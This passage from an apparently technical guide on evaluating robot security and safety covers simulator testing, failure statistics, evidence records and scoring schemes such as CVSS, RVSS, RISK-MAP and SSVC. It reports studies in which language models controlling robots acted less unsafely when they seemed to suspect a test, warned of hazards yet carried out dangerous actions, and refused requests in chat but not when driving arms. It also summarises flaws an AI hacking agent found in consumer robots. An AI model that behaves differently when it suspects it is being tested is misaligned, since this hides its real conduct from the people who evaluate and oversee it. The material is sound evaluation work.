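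A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models in household and laboratory scenes. In the runs with a continuously controlled robot where the model's reasoning was visible, 6% showed signs that the model suspected a test. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, but a test that looks artificial could make a robot seem safer than it is.

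### Correcting a simulator with real runs

To calibrate the simulator, the reviewer drives the real robot through a few dozen ordinary movements with nobody nearby and gives the simulated robot the same commands. Engineers then adjust the simulated mass, friction and delay until the two robots move alike, a process called system identification. They should set aside some of the real runs to test the simulator, because it may match only the runs used to tune it.

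Some error will remain. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for it with paired runs, in which the real and simulated robots face the same conditions. The simplest version of their estimate is

μ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first term is the average result of N extra simulations. The second is the average difference between the real result Y and the simulated result f over n paired runs.

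Suppose the simulated ward robot fails to stop before reaching a dummy in 10% of 1,000 runs. In 60 paired runs, the real robot fails 12 times (20%) and the simulated one 9 times (15%). The simulator therefore underestimates the failure rate by about 5 percentage points, and adding this to the original 10% gives a corrected estimate of 15%. The margin of error of this estimate depends mainly on how often the real and simulated results differ in the 60 paired runs.

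Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down. With 60 paired trials and several hundred extra simulations, the method could reduce the number of real trials needed by about 20% to 25%. In one set of conditions, the real and simulated results were almost unrelated, and the extra simulations didn't help. Calibration therefore helps only if the simulator is already reasonably good. Harmless calibration runs also provide no evidence about the force of a collision.

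### Real controllers with a simulated body

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the reviewer wires the robot's real controllers to a simulator that stands in for its body. The simulator calculates what the laser scanner would detect and sends the safety controller the matching electrical signals. The controller responds as it would on the ward, and the simulator moves the simulated robot according to that response.

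Engineers already use this method for equipment that is too dangerous or expensive to attack. In *Experimental Impact Analysis of Cyberattacks in Power Systems using Digital Real-Time Testbeds* (2023), researchers connected a simulated power grid to a real protective relay, which disconnects part of a grid when it detects a fault, and measured the effects of simulated attacks in real time. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes real industrial controllers that run parts of a simulated nuclear plant. Real equipment can reveal flaws in particular devices and protocols that a software imitation might not reproduce.

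On the ward robot, this test can show whether the safety controller is independent of the main computer. The reviewer takes over the main computer, has a simulated visitor step in front of the scanner, and records whether the stop signal arrives and how many milliseconds it takes. The simulator has to deliver readings on time, because if the controller needs one every millisecond and one arrives late, it may stop for a reason unrelated to the attack.

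Testers can combine real and simulated parts in other ways. *alurity, a toolbox for robot cybersecurity* (2020) describes a test of the same type of ABB arm that Quarta's team had attacked. The arm and its handheld pendant were real, the attacker was simulated, and the controller was either real or an emulation of parts of its firmware. A test report should list the real parts, because an emulated controller may lack a check that the real one performs.

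### Dummies, tethers and the ward

If the reviewer still needs to measure a collision, the real robot has to move. It runs in an enclosure that keeps people out, on a tether that limits its reach or catches it if it falls. The team needs a way to cut the robot's power from outside the enclosure, through wiring that the attack can't affect, and should test this cutoff before every session.

The team starts with slow impacts and compares each measurement with a prediction. For a blow to a movable chest at 0.5 metres per second, the contact formula predicts about 240 newtons. If a dummy chest registers 400 newtons, the formula doesn't fit this arm, and the team should stop until it knows why. The team may not need to hit the dummy at full speed, because it can measure the arm's top speed in empty space and record the full-speed force as a calculated value.

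Some dangerous behaviour can be tested without a collision with a dummy. *RedVLA* (2026) tested two VLAs on real Franka arms, which succeeded more than 90% of the time at simple tasks such as putting a cup on a bowl. The researchers then placed a knife on the target object and stood cups in the arm's path. The arms grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials. Ten trials per task give only a rough estimate of the rate, but they show that the behaviour happens on a real robot.

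A tether may change how a robot falls, and a dummy can't show how a patient with brittle bones would fare. The enclosure also lacks the ward's floor, Wi-Fi and staff, so a site trial may still be necessary. During the trial, the hospital moves patients elsewhere and has someone hold a wired stop button. The reviewer gives the attack a harmless goal, such as sending the robot to a taped square on the floor instead of the stairwell. Tests that involve the vendor's cloud need the vendor's permission. The team stops if a message arrives more than a tenth of a second late, because that delay would use up the safety margin calculated for the robot's protective stop. Afterwards, the team reinstalls clean software and checks the safety settings, so the test doesn't leave attackers a way in.

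### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the robot completes n runs and never does the dangerous thing. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For more than about 30 runs, this bound is close to 3/n.

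| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Time at 5 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 250 hours |

A bound of 1% isn't very reassuring for a busy robot. At 40 deliveries a day, a robot with that failure rate would fail every two or three days. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Repeating the same test many times also provides less information than running the same number of different tests. Alt's study included 3,920 runs with a hazard, but the objects in each task stayed in the same positions, so repeated runs with one model differed only because of the model's randomness. Alt therefore based the statistics on the 11 tasks rather than on the individual runs.

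The 3/n rule bounds the average failure rate over the tested conditions, not the failure rate an attacker can cause by choosing the condition. If condition c occurs with probability q(c) and the robot then fails with probability p(c), the average is Σ q(c)p(c), but the attacker can choose the condition with the largest p(c). Suppose glare in one doorway blinds the camera every time, but occurs in only one run in 500. There is a 55% chance that 300 random runs will include no glare. If the robot did not fail in those runs, the tester would correctly report an average failure rate below 1%, yet an attacker who waited for the glare would succeed every time. The method of Badithela and colleagues has the same limitation because it assumes that testers draw the conditions at random.

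The reviewer has to look for the worst conditions, including bad lighting, heavy loads and awkward arm positions. Dividing 300 runs among 20 such conditions leaves only 15 for each, and 15 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer should report what the team tried and for how long, but should not convert this into a probability of attack. Run counts matter much less for an ordinary software flaw that can be exploited every time, because one success is enough to show the danger.

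### Scoring words, commands and outcomes separately

Failure-First, a research project that also sells services, proposed in 2026 that testers give every robot response three scores, one for the text, one for the action the model requests, and one for what physically happens. None of its 58 test responses, mostly from small models, was an outright refusal, and half combined a safety warning with the requested action.

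Larger studies support separate scores. Alt gave models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. For example, one instruction was to mix two bottles that contained bleach and acid. The models chose the unsafe action 14% of the time when asked in chat what a robot should do, and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of all unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

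The rise came entirely from three models whose parameters anyone can download. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. But Sun and colleagues tested only closed models, and all of them refused less often when they controlled a robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when it controlled the real arm. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and controls. A hospital can't assume that a closed model will behave as well in a robot as it does in chat, and has to test the model in its own robot.

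Evaluators can also combine separate scores. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports how often a robot's model refuses a hazardous request and how often the robot completes a hazardous plan. If the model refuses 60% of requests and the robot completes half of the remaining plans, 20% of all requests end in a dangerous action.

Failure-First estimates the cost of each layer as follows.

| Layer | What testers need | Estimated cost | Known weakness |
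|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A language model as grader, checked on harmless examples | $5 to $50 per test run | The project's grader wrongly flagged 12 of 39 harmless responses |
| Action | A model trained to judge movement commands | $500 to $5,000 for a prototype | A small pilot grader rated 56% of responses to attacks as safe |
| Physical outcome | A simulator, real robots and agreed harm thresholds | $15,000 to $170,000 per area of use | Simulated contact differs from real contact |

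These figures are rough. The project's forecast that physical scoring would take one to three years was too pessimistic. Within months, Sun's team had run 864 real trials, and Alt had scored outcomes without a grader, using the simulator's record of where each object and liquid ended up.

Failure-First would call a response safe only if all three scores are safe. That rule doesn't suit a physical risk review, because a robot that gives an insulting reply but stays still would fail, and an attack through the middleware produces no text to score. The physical outcome should determine the harm estimate, and the other scores help to locate the fault. If the model refuses in words but the arm moves, the fault is in how the robot turns the model's output into commands. If the model issues a dangerous command but no harm results, the reviewer needs to know whether a safety limit blocked the command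 or the gripper missed.

A robot can easily seem safe because it is too clumsy to complete a harmful task. Alt also gave the models a harmless version of each task. In the continuously controlled tests, 37% of the failures to finish these harmless versions followed a failed movement, partly because the simulated arm couldn't reach. A reviewer should also test harmless versions, because a robot that can't pick up a harmless bottle will also seem to refuse to pick up a bottle of bleach.

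## Recording what was observed, what was inferred and what is missing

By the end of testing, the reviewer of the ward robot has claims backed by very different evidence. A log shows that the controller accepted a speed command. A calculation gives the force on a patient's chest. The vendor promised in an email that the safety limits can't be changed remotely, but nobody has checked. If the report states all three with the same confidence, the head of facilities can't tell which might be wrong.

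The reviewer therefore keeps an evidence record, a table with one entry for every link of every path. The limits that should stop an attack and the injury at the end count as links too. Each entry contains:

- **The claim**, worded narrowly enough that somebody could prove it wrong.
- **Its standing.** "Observed" means that someone saw it in a test or a record, "inferred" that someone reasoned it out from what they saw, and "missing" that nobody knows yet.
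- **The source**, including whether the reviewer saw the test or only read about it.
- **The version and conditions** for which the claim holds.
- **The reasoning behind an inference**, and what would overturn it.

A path is no better supported than its weakest link. A path with five observed links followed by one inferred link is inferred, not five-sixths proven. Each additional inference weakens it further. If three independent inferences each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%. When two separate paths lead to the same physical effect, the reviewer can rely on the better-supported one.

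### An AI agent and three consumer robots

The March 2026 study *Cybersecurity AI* shows why the record needs this much detail. It used CAI, an AI hacking agent, to find 38 flaws in a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Alias Robotics conducted the study with outside collaborators and a researcher at IOActive. The company develops CAI and also makes a defence system for robots, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks are easy.

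For each robot, the operators gave the agent only the product's name and access to the machine. The agent looked for networks and radios, tested them for weaknesses, built working attacks where it could, and assessed what each attack made possible. A human operator guided the work throughout and stepped in when a test reached a vendor's cloud. The researchers credit the agent with finding the flaws autonomously, but they didn't run it without an operator, so it's unclear how much the operators contributed.

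| Robot | Flaws | Critical or high | Examples of what the team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | 8 | Root access without a password; a list of 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | 12 | Bluetooth connection without pairing; owners' email addresses |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 10 | 16 commands accepted from a stranger |

The team scored the severity of the flaws itself. Some of the 38 flaws have little to do with movement. The window cleaner's list, for example, includes two data-protection findings and a phone app that is easy to decompile, or turn back into readable code.

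The agent needed about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. The researchers note that the agent's times are approximate and weren't controlled measurements. An outside team did assess the exoskeleton without the agent and got similar results in about 5 hours. The record could therefore list "the agent helped find these flaws within hours" as observed, but "AI makes such tests about five times faster" only as inferred. A controlled trial, with and without the agent on the same robots, could overturn that inference.

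### The window cleaner on a pane

The most alarming claim about the window cleaner is that a stranger could make it fall off a building. The entries for that claim might look like this.

| Link | Standing | Basis and conditions | What would overturn an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger can connect by Bluetooth | Observed | The study; Bluetooth firmware from April 2022 | |
| The robot obeys the stranger's commands | Observed | The study; 16 commands, including movement and motor control | |
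| This works from 70 metres away | Inferred | The radio module's datasheet | A range test through walls and glass |
| A command stops the suction on a pane | Inferred | The robot accepts motor commands | Firmware that refuses to stop the suction on glass |
| The robot falls to the ground | Inferred | It needs suction to stay up | A safety rope that holds |
| It hits somebody | Missing | Depends on the building and who is below | |

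The study doesn't mention a rope, but HOBOT supplies one with the S7 Pro and rates it for a pull of 230 kilograms-force. If a 1.5 kg robot dropped 3 metres before the rope tightened, then stopped within 5 centimetres, the average force would be about 92 kilograms-force. The peak might be twice that, which is still below the rating. The knot or the fixture may well fail before the rope does.

The robot also has a backup battery that holds it on the glass for 20 minutes in a power cut. The battery may not help against an attacker, because a command to stop the suction motor could work on battery power too.

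The rope can prevent a fall only if the owner secures it. HOBOT's *Important Safety Precautions*, from the manual for an older model, tells users to tie the rope to an indoor fixture and, if the window has no balcony, to keep people away from the ground below. A reviewer can't mark either protection as observed without checking the site.

### Motors that might run backwards

One of the exoskeleton's flaws sounds worse than a fall from a window, because the machine is strapped to a person. Software can read a byte as a number from −128 to 127 or from 0 to 255, so the same byte can mean −10 or 246. The team found a function in the code of the exoskeleton's phone app that converts the first kind of number into the second. They inferred that this might turn a small backward push from the motor into a large forward one.

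The team never triggered this and clearly marked it as a finding from code alone, but still gave it a severity score of 8.0. The inference depends on how the motor controllers read the byte, which the team doesn't report. If the controllers read it as a number from −128 to 127, 246 turns back into −10 and the motor behaves normally. A bench test with nobody in the exoskeleton could settle the question.

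A simpler attack would be to send an ordinary motor command. According to the study's list of flaws, the exoskeleton accepts 177 commands from anyone who connects. But the team found those commands by decompiling the app, and describes no test in which a stranger's command ran the motors. The list also includes a pairing secret that other users can obtain, although another entry describes the connection as needing no pairing. A reviewer should ask whether the motor commands require that secret.

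The evidence is more direct for WHILL's electric wheelchairs, which also carry people. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking* reports that researchers demonstrated a Bluetooth flaw that lets strangers control the wheelchairs. That result can't fill the gap in the exoskeleton's record, even though both machines accept Bluetooth connections without authentication.

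### Other people's lawnmowers

The team got root access to one Hookii mower and found a login shared by every mower in the fleet. The login worked on the vendor's message server, whose management account still had its factory password. The team used that account to list 267 connected mowers and confirmed through it that they could publish commands to any of them.

The study doesn't report that anyone else's mower moved or started its blades, and sending such a command to a stranger's mower would have been reckless. "An attacker can start 267 mowers" is therefore an inference. It depends on the mowers carrying out whatever commands arrive from the server, and on no interlock stopping the blades. The team could test both by buying a second mower, removing its blades and sending it a command through the server, much as the researcher who studied Shark vacuums used two of his own.

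Taking the mower off the local Wi-Fi may not protect it, because it has its own cellular modem. The team found no documented way for the owner to turn the modem off.

### What an absence of findings means

Suppose the ward robot's report contains no finding about the arm's torque limit. The testers may have attacked the limit 50 times and failed, they may have run out of time, or the vendor may have refused permission. The head of facilities is likely to take the missing finding as good news in all three cases, so the record should have a separate entry for each.

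| Entry | What the reviewer adds | Example from the three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and not found | What the team tried, how often, and whether the test could have detected the problem | 18 guessed web addresses for privacy requests, none of which existed |
| Not tested | The reason, and what a test would require | Database passwords found in the exoskeleton's software, which nobody tried on the live databases |
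| Could not be tested | The obstacle, such as danger, cost or lack of permission | Moving mowers that belong to other people |

The privacy example shows how easily a report can mix up these entries. Because the 18 addresses were missing, the team's list includes a high-severity finding that the window cleaner's maker has implemented no data rights. The test shows only that those addresses don't exist, and an owner might still be able to make a request by email.

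The study's list of flaws doesn't fully support its conclusion that none of the 38 took robotics expertise to exploit once the agent had found them. Two have no working attack, and the team inferred another, an unlocked hardware port, from the chip maker's default settings. The team also saw a leak of data about another company's air conditioner, but only once, and couldn't reproduce it. A reviewer would record that flaw as "observed once, not reproduced".

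In the results, the team writes that an attacker "could" disable the suction motors, but in the discussion it treats this as an established capability. A co-author repeated the stronger claim in a post for IOActive. The post also lists a Bluetooth range of 70 metres for the exoskeleton, but in the paper that figure comes from the datasheet for the window cleaner's radio. Reviewers should therefore cite the original test wherever they can.

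A buyer who searches the public CVE catalogue won't find any of the 38 flaws, and may wrongly conclude that none were found. The team decided not to request CVE numbers for them, and Hypershell told the team that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports.

### Claims, arguments and reasons for doubt

Safety engineers use an assurance case to connect evidence to a conclusion more formally. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts. For the window cleaner, the claim might be "this robot won't fall on a pedestrian". The evidence could be an inspection of the tied rope, and the argument is the reasoning for why a tied rope supports the claim. A side claim is a stated assumption, for example that someone checks the knot before every use. A defeater is a reason for doubt, such as a fixture that might come loose.

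*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, asks engineers to search for and record defeaters, which are reasons an argument might be wrong, because people tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. It also requires evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One way to check this is to divide the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true by the chance if it is false.

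Suppose the ward robot's controller rejects a hostile command while its motors are disconnected. A secure controller might do this 95% of the time, and an insecure one 90% of the time because it is in a fault state. The ratio of these rates is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the rejection provides very little evidence that the controller is secure. If the controller has just accepted an ordinary command, the rate for an insecure controller might fall to 5%, which raises the ratio to 19.

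*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each reason for doubt, with fields for the source, version, conditions, rationale, remaining risk and events that should prompt another review. These fields are similar to those in the evidence record.

The worked example is a drone that avoids collisions by combining radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the sensors compensating for one another's errors, but the card records that poorly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce them. The proposed fix is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun. Not every drone can do this, so the card lists the doubt as unresolved.

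Evidence recorded in a tidy form can still be unsound. The same card counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a 2-second limit, without explaining how. It also reports the problem in two of eight test flights and in 15% of 100 missions, without explaining how the two figures are related. But the numbers appear side by side, so a reader can notice what is unexplained and ask about it.

Some engineers measure confidence by counting how many doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this method, in which 9|10 means that nine of ten doubts have been resolved, and notes that other researchers have criticised it. The count gives every doubt the same weight, so 9|10 could mean that nine trivial doubts are resolved and the one that matters is not. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can also game the process by choosing easy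 doubts.

Doubts about the site are easy to miss because they concern things outside the machine. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore adds a category for assumptions about where and how a system operates. The ward robot's record also needs to list such assumptions, for example that visitors can't reach the socket behind the bed.

### What a vendor means by "not affected"

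When researchers find a flaw in a widely used software component, customers of every product that contains it want to know whether they are at risk. Vendors can answer in a machine-readable format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. Each statement concerns one flaw and carries a version number and dates. If a vendor says nothing about a flaw, no status applies by default. An evidence record should follow the same rule, so that readers don't take a missing entry to mean "safe".

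A vendor who claims "not affected" has to explain why. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists five standard reasons:

- The product doesn't contain the component.
- The component doesn't contain the flawed code.
- The product never runs that code.
- An attacker can't control the code.
- A built-in protection blocks the attack.

The fourth reason applies when an attacker can't exploit the flaw "without exploiting at least one other vulnerability". It needs particular care in a robot review because that other vulnerability may be the previous arrow on the ward robot's path graph. CISA's guidance doesn't cover chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks, and it leaves customers free to reject a vendor's statement. The reviewer should check every "not affected" statement against the graph.

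Such statements are still useful, because many alarms are false. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) collected 75 cases in which a popular open-source project used a component with a known flaw. In 70.7% of them, experts judged that the project wasn't affected, usually because the program never ran the flawed code. Even when a program can run that code, whether an attacker can exploit it may also depend on the program's settings and the environment it runs in. The sample contains mature, popular software, so the percentage may differ for robot firmware.

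The judgements are hard to make. Five experts first labelled the same 15 cases and reached an agreement score of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The most accurate AI agent got the status right in 89% of cases but the category of reason right in only 78%. A program that always answered "not affected" would have got 71% of the statuses right.

Automatic scanners also differ in the flaws they find. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven of them on 48 software packages. The totals ranged from 191 flaws to 18,680, and the two most similar tools shared only 69% of their combined findings. Tools that used similar databases of flaws tended to give more similar results. If a scanner finds nothing on the ward robot, the reviewer should record which scanner it was and which database it used.

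A customer can rarely confirm a "not affected" statement. One developer interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) pointed out that the only way to prove it wrong is to build a working attack.

### Keeping evidence apart from judgement

Intelligence analysts also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. US intelligence standards require analysts to distinguish what their sources report from their own assumptions and judgements. Analysts also must not combine the likelihood of an event and their confidence in that assessment in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

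A reviewer could write about the window cleaner in the same way: "The robot accepted 16 commands from a stranger. We judge it likely that a stranger could also stop the suction on a pane. Our confidence is low, because nobody has tried it." The Robotic Hacking Community's ratings of physical effects are also judgements, so a reviewer who cites them should label them as inferred.

### Which gaps to close first

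Every robot has more unknowns than anyone can test, so a cautious hospital could always find a reason to wait while somebody keeps cleaning the windows from a ladder. But most unknowns don't matter to a particular decision. For each gap, the reviewer can ask whether the hospital would act differently if the answer were alarming rather than reassuring. If it wouldn't, the gap can wait.

Suppose the hospital wants all three consumer robots: the mower for its garden, the window cleaner for the panes above the entrance, and the exoskeleton for physiotherapy on the stairs.

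| Gap | If the answer is reassuring | If the answer is alarming | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger stop the suction on a pane? | Tie the rope and close the pavement | The same | No |
| Can a stranger run the exoskeleton's motors? | Use it with a therapist present | Don't use it on stairs | Yes |
| Do the mowers obey commands from the shared server? | Mow while patients are nearby | Mow only behind a locked gate | Yes |
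| What is the window cleaner's real Bluetooth range? | Tie the rope and close the pavement | The same | No |

The suction question is the most dramatic of the four, but the hospital doesn't have to answer it, because the rope and the closed pavement are sensible precautions even without an attacker. No equally simple precaution can replace the missing information about the exoskeleton, so filling that gap comes first.

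To decide whether a test is worth its cost, the reviewer can calculate a break-even point. Suppose the hospital won't use the exoskeleton on stairs without a test, the treatment it would miss is worth €20,000, and a reliable bench test costs €2,000. The test is worthwhile if the chance of a reassuring answer is more than 2,000/20,000, or 10%. The reviewer only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below 10%.

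Gaps that look harmless separately can matter together. Either a closed pavement or a rope that holds would probably be enough to prevent an injury, but if nobody has checked either, a fall could kill someone. The reviewer should look for gaps that rely on the same protection or on each other, and rank them as a single gap.

Some important information will still be missing when the hospital has to decide. The hospital can then assume the worse answer, or postpone only the uses that depend on the missing information. For example, it might let patients try the exoskeleton on a flat floor in an overhead harness, but keep it off the stairs until somebody has tested the motors.

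## Scores, legal duties and the decision to deploy

The head of facilities now has a list of paths to the ward robot's motors, an estimate of the harm each could cause, and a record of what is still unknown. Several scoring systems produce a single number, which would be easier to act on. Most of these systems rate software flaws or defences, so a hospital that wants to set a pass mark has to know what the number leaves out.

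### CVSS 4.0 and its safety values

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS. The current version, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has Threat and Supplemental inputs as well as the Base and Environmental ones. Threat inputs describe how far attackers have got in exploiting a flaw, and Supplemental inputs add facts without changing the score. SecurityWeek reported that this version added safety to both the Environmental and Supplemental groups.

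Suppose a flaw gives anyone on the ward network root access to the robot's main computer, with no password and no help from a user. Its base score is 8.7. The score stays at 8.7 whether the manufacturer labels the flaw's supplemental Safety value "Present" or "Negligible". If the hospital uses an environmental input to record that the flaw could predictably injure a person, the score rises to 9.7.

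Neither input measures how severe the injury would be. *Safety*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, applies "Present" to three consequence categories in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, which range from a major injury to several deaths. For the environmental input, CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* requires only that someone "can be predictably injured". If the underlying flaw were the same, the score would therefore rise from 8.7 to 9.7 both for a vacuum cleaner that trips a care home resident and for a robot arm that breaks a skull. The scale ends at 10, so no injury could add more than 1.3 points to this flaw's score.

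Local conditions can move a score much further in the other direction. *Worked Examples*, an independent guide to CVSS, lowers the score of a flaw in remote-login software from 10.0 to 5.9 after accounting for the owner's circumstances. A hospital that skips the environmental inputs is using a score that isn't specific to its site.

### A score designed for robots

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, adapted an earlier version, CVSS 3.0, to robots. Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) adds the age of the flaw and the danger to people, and distinguishes a robot in a public place from one in a restricted or isolated area. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up and capped at 10:

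Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI × Y

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2H]

- AV is how the attacker reaches the robot, AC how complex the attack is, PR what access it needs, and UI whether a user has to help.
- Y is the age weight, from 1.0 for a new flaw to 1.5 for one reported more than three years ago.
- C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.
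- H is 0.35 if people could get hurt, 0.15 if only the surroundings could suffer, and 0 if there is no danger.

The worked example is a flaw that lets strangers control small educational robots made by Robotis. The attacker needs a nearby network (0.62) and physical access in a restricted area (0.4), so AV is 0.62 × 0.4, or 0.248. With AC at 0.77, PR and UI at 0.85 each and Y at 1.2, exploitability is 1.36. Integrity and availability are both 0.56, confidentiality is 0 and H is 0.15, so impact is 6.33. The total rounds up to 7.7, compared with 9.1 under CVSS 3.0. (The paper's discussion gives the age weight as 1.1, but only the 1.2 from its own list of weights produces 7.7.)

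| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Robotis educational robots obey strangers | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| A stranger can run commands on a VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| A stranger can change protected settings on a Universal Robots arm | 10 | 10 |
| A program in ROS 2 middleware never quits | 0 | 5.9 |

Lowering the score of a toy-sized robot makes sense. But the VGo, a screen on a slow wheeled base, gets the same score as an industrial arm because scores are capped at 10, although Mayoral Vilches and colleagues see little danger in it. H also has a single value for any human injury, worth about 2.7 points, so RVSS, like CVSS, doesn't distinguish minor injuries from severe ones. The middleware flaw scores 5.9 because the team assumed the worst case for people, without naming an affected robot.

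### What RISK-MAP's percentage measures

*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) presents RISK-MAP, a four-step method for scoring a whole robot instead of one flaw. The paper sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences, collected from 100 studies, into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications, and the social interface through which people talk to the robot.

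1. Give each attack a severity, which is its likelihood times its impact, each from 0 to 1.
2. Remove the attacks that don't apply to this robot.
3. For each defence, multiply how well it can stop a given attack by how fully the robot implements it. Call the result ε.
4. Combine the defences against each attack as κ = 1 − Π(1 − ε), then average κ over all attacks, weighted by severity.

An imaginary robot faces two attacks. Forged speed commands have a severity of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Encryption could stop 75% of them but is only half implemented, so its ε is 0.375. A fully implemented intrusion detector has an ε of 0.5. Together the two defences cover 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.5), or 69%. Hidden voice commands have a severity of 0.24 and no defence. The robot's score is (0.48 × 0.69) / (0.48 + 0.24), or 46%.

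The percentage is therefore the severity-weighted share of known attacks that the assessors believe the robot's defences cover. It doesn't measure the chance that an attack will fail or that nobody will get hurt. If the maker removed the microphone, the voice attack would no longer apply and the score would rise to 69%, even though the defences hadn't changed. Surve and colleagues warn about this effect and advise against ranking robots with very different abilities.

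| Robot | Score | Weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Reward hacking (the AI meets its target in an unintended way), interference with timing |
| Unitree G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Unauthorised control, tampering while running, attacks on the model |
| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Replayed messages, denial of service, buffer manipulation |

The margins come from a Monte Carlo simulation in which the team recalculated each score 1,000 times, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%. This tests whether the score stays stable when the ratings are slightly off, but not whether the ratings are right. The team took the ratings from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, without attacking the robots. If a datasheet advertises encryption that doesn't work, all 1,000 recalculations use the same wrong rating. Narrow margins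 are also to be expected because the score averages dozens of ratings, whose random errors partly cancel out.

Two of the method's assumptions matter for physical risk. It treats defences as independent. If the encryption and the intrusion detector both run on the main computer, an attacker with root access could switch off both, yet the score would still count 69% coverage. It also gives an attack the same severity for every robot it applies to, regardless of the robot's weight or who is near it.

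The likelihoods are also uncertain, because Surve and colleagues found no major public attack on a humanoid that could be used to estimate them. Much of their evidence comes from other machines, such as the unsigned pendant software that Quarta and colleagues found on a factory arm. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a teardown of one production humanoid's software, calls the seven-layer model useful vocabulary but objects that the field still lacks the attacks and tests to fill it. That objection is fair, though the evidence does include a small humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, that fell when other software delayed its balance control. RISK-MAP also scores each layer from 0 to 5, and a reviewer who doesn't trust the total could still use the layers and the list of attacks to look for missing paths.

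### An action instead of a number

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. To use SSVC, an organisation that runs the affected system answers four questions about a flaw and follows its answers through a decision tree.

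| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting it? | No known attack; published attack; active attacks |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| What is the human impact? | Low; medium; high; very high |

In the Software Engineering Institute's report on the method, human impact combines a rating for safety with one for damage to the organisation's work. Each branch ends in one of four actions for the owner, in rising order of urgency: defer the repair, schedule it, make it outside the normal maintenance cycle, or make it immediately. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that suppliers and owners share these categories but act on them differently. CISA has its own tree for US public bodies and critical infrastructure, also with four outcomes.

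The tree's outcome is to act immediately if criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the ward robot's remote support service, anyone on the internet can reach that service, a script can carry out the attack, and the human impact is very high. The outcome is to defer if there is no known attack, exposure is small, the attack cannot be automated, and the impact is low.

SSVC suits a hospital better than a score does because it accounts for local exposure and recommends an action. Its safety scale also distinguishes one death from several. But CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* rates a flaw as catastrophic if any of several conditions holds, including the total loss of the machine. Under a literal reading, a humanoid that wrecks itself in an empty room gets the same rating as an attack that kills several people, so the reviewer should note which condition led to the rating. SSVC also covers only part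 of the hospital's decision. It helps the owner decide how soon to repair a flaw, but there may be no repair for a planner that obeys a printed sign.

### Deploy, add conditions, delay or refuse

The head of facilities can approve the robot as proposed, approve it with conditions, delay the decision, or refuse. A delay makes sense when a specific missing fact could change the decision and someone has agreed to find it by a set date. A delay with no date has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has to justify it. Refusal is right when serious harm remains possible under every condition the hospital could realistically maintain. The drawback of refusing is that nurses would have to keep carrying the water themselves.

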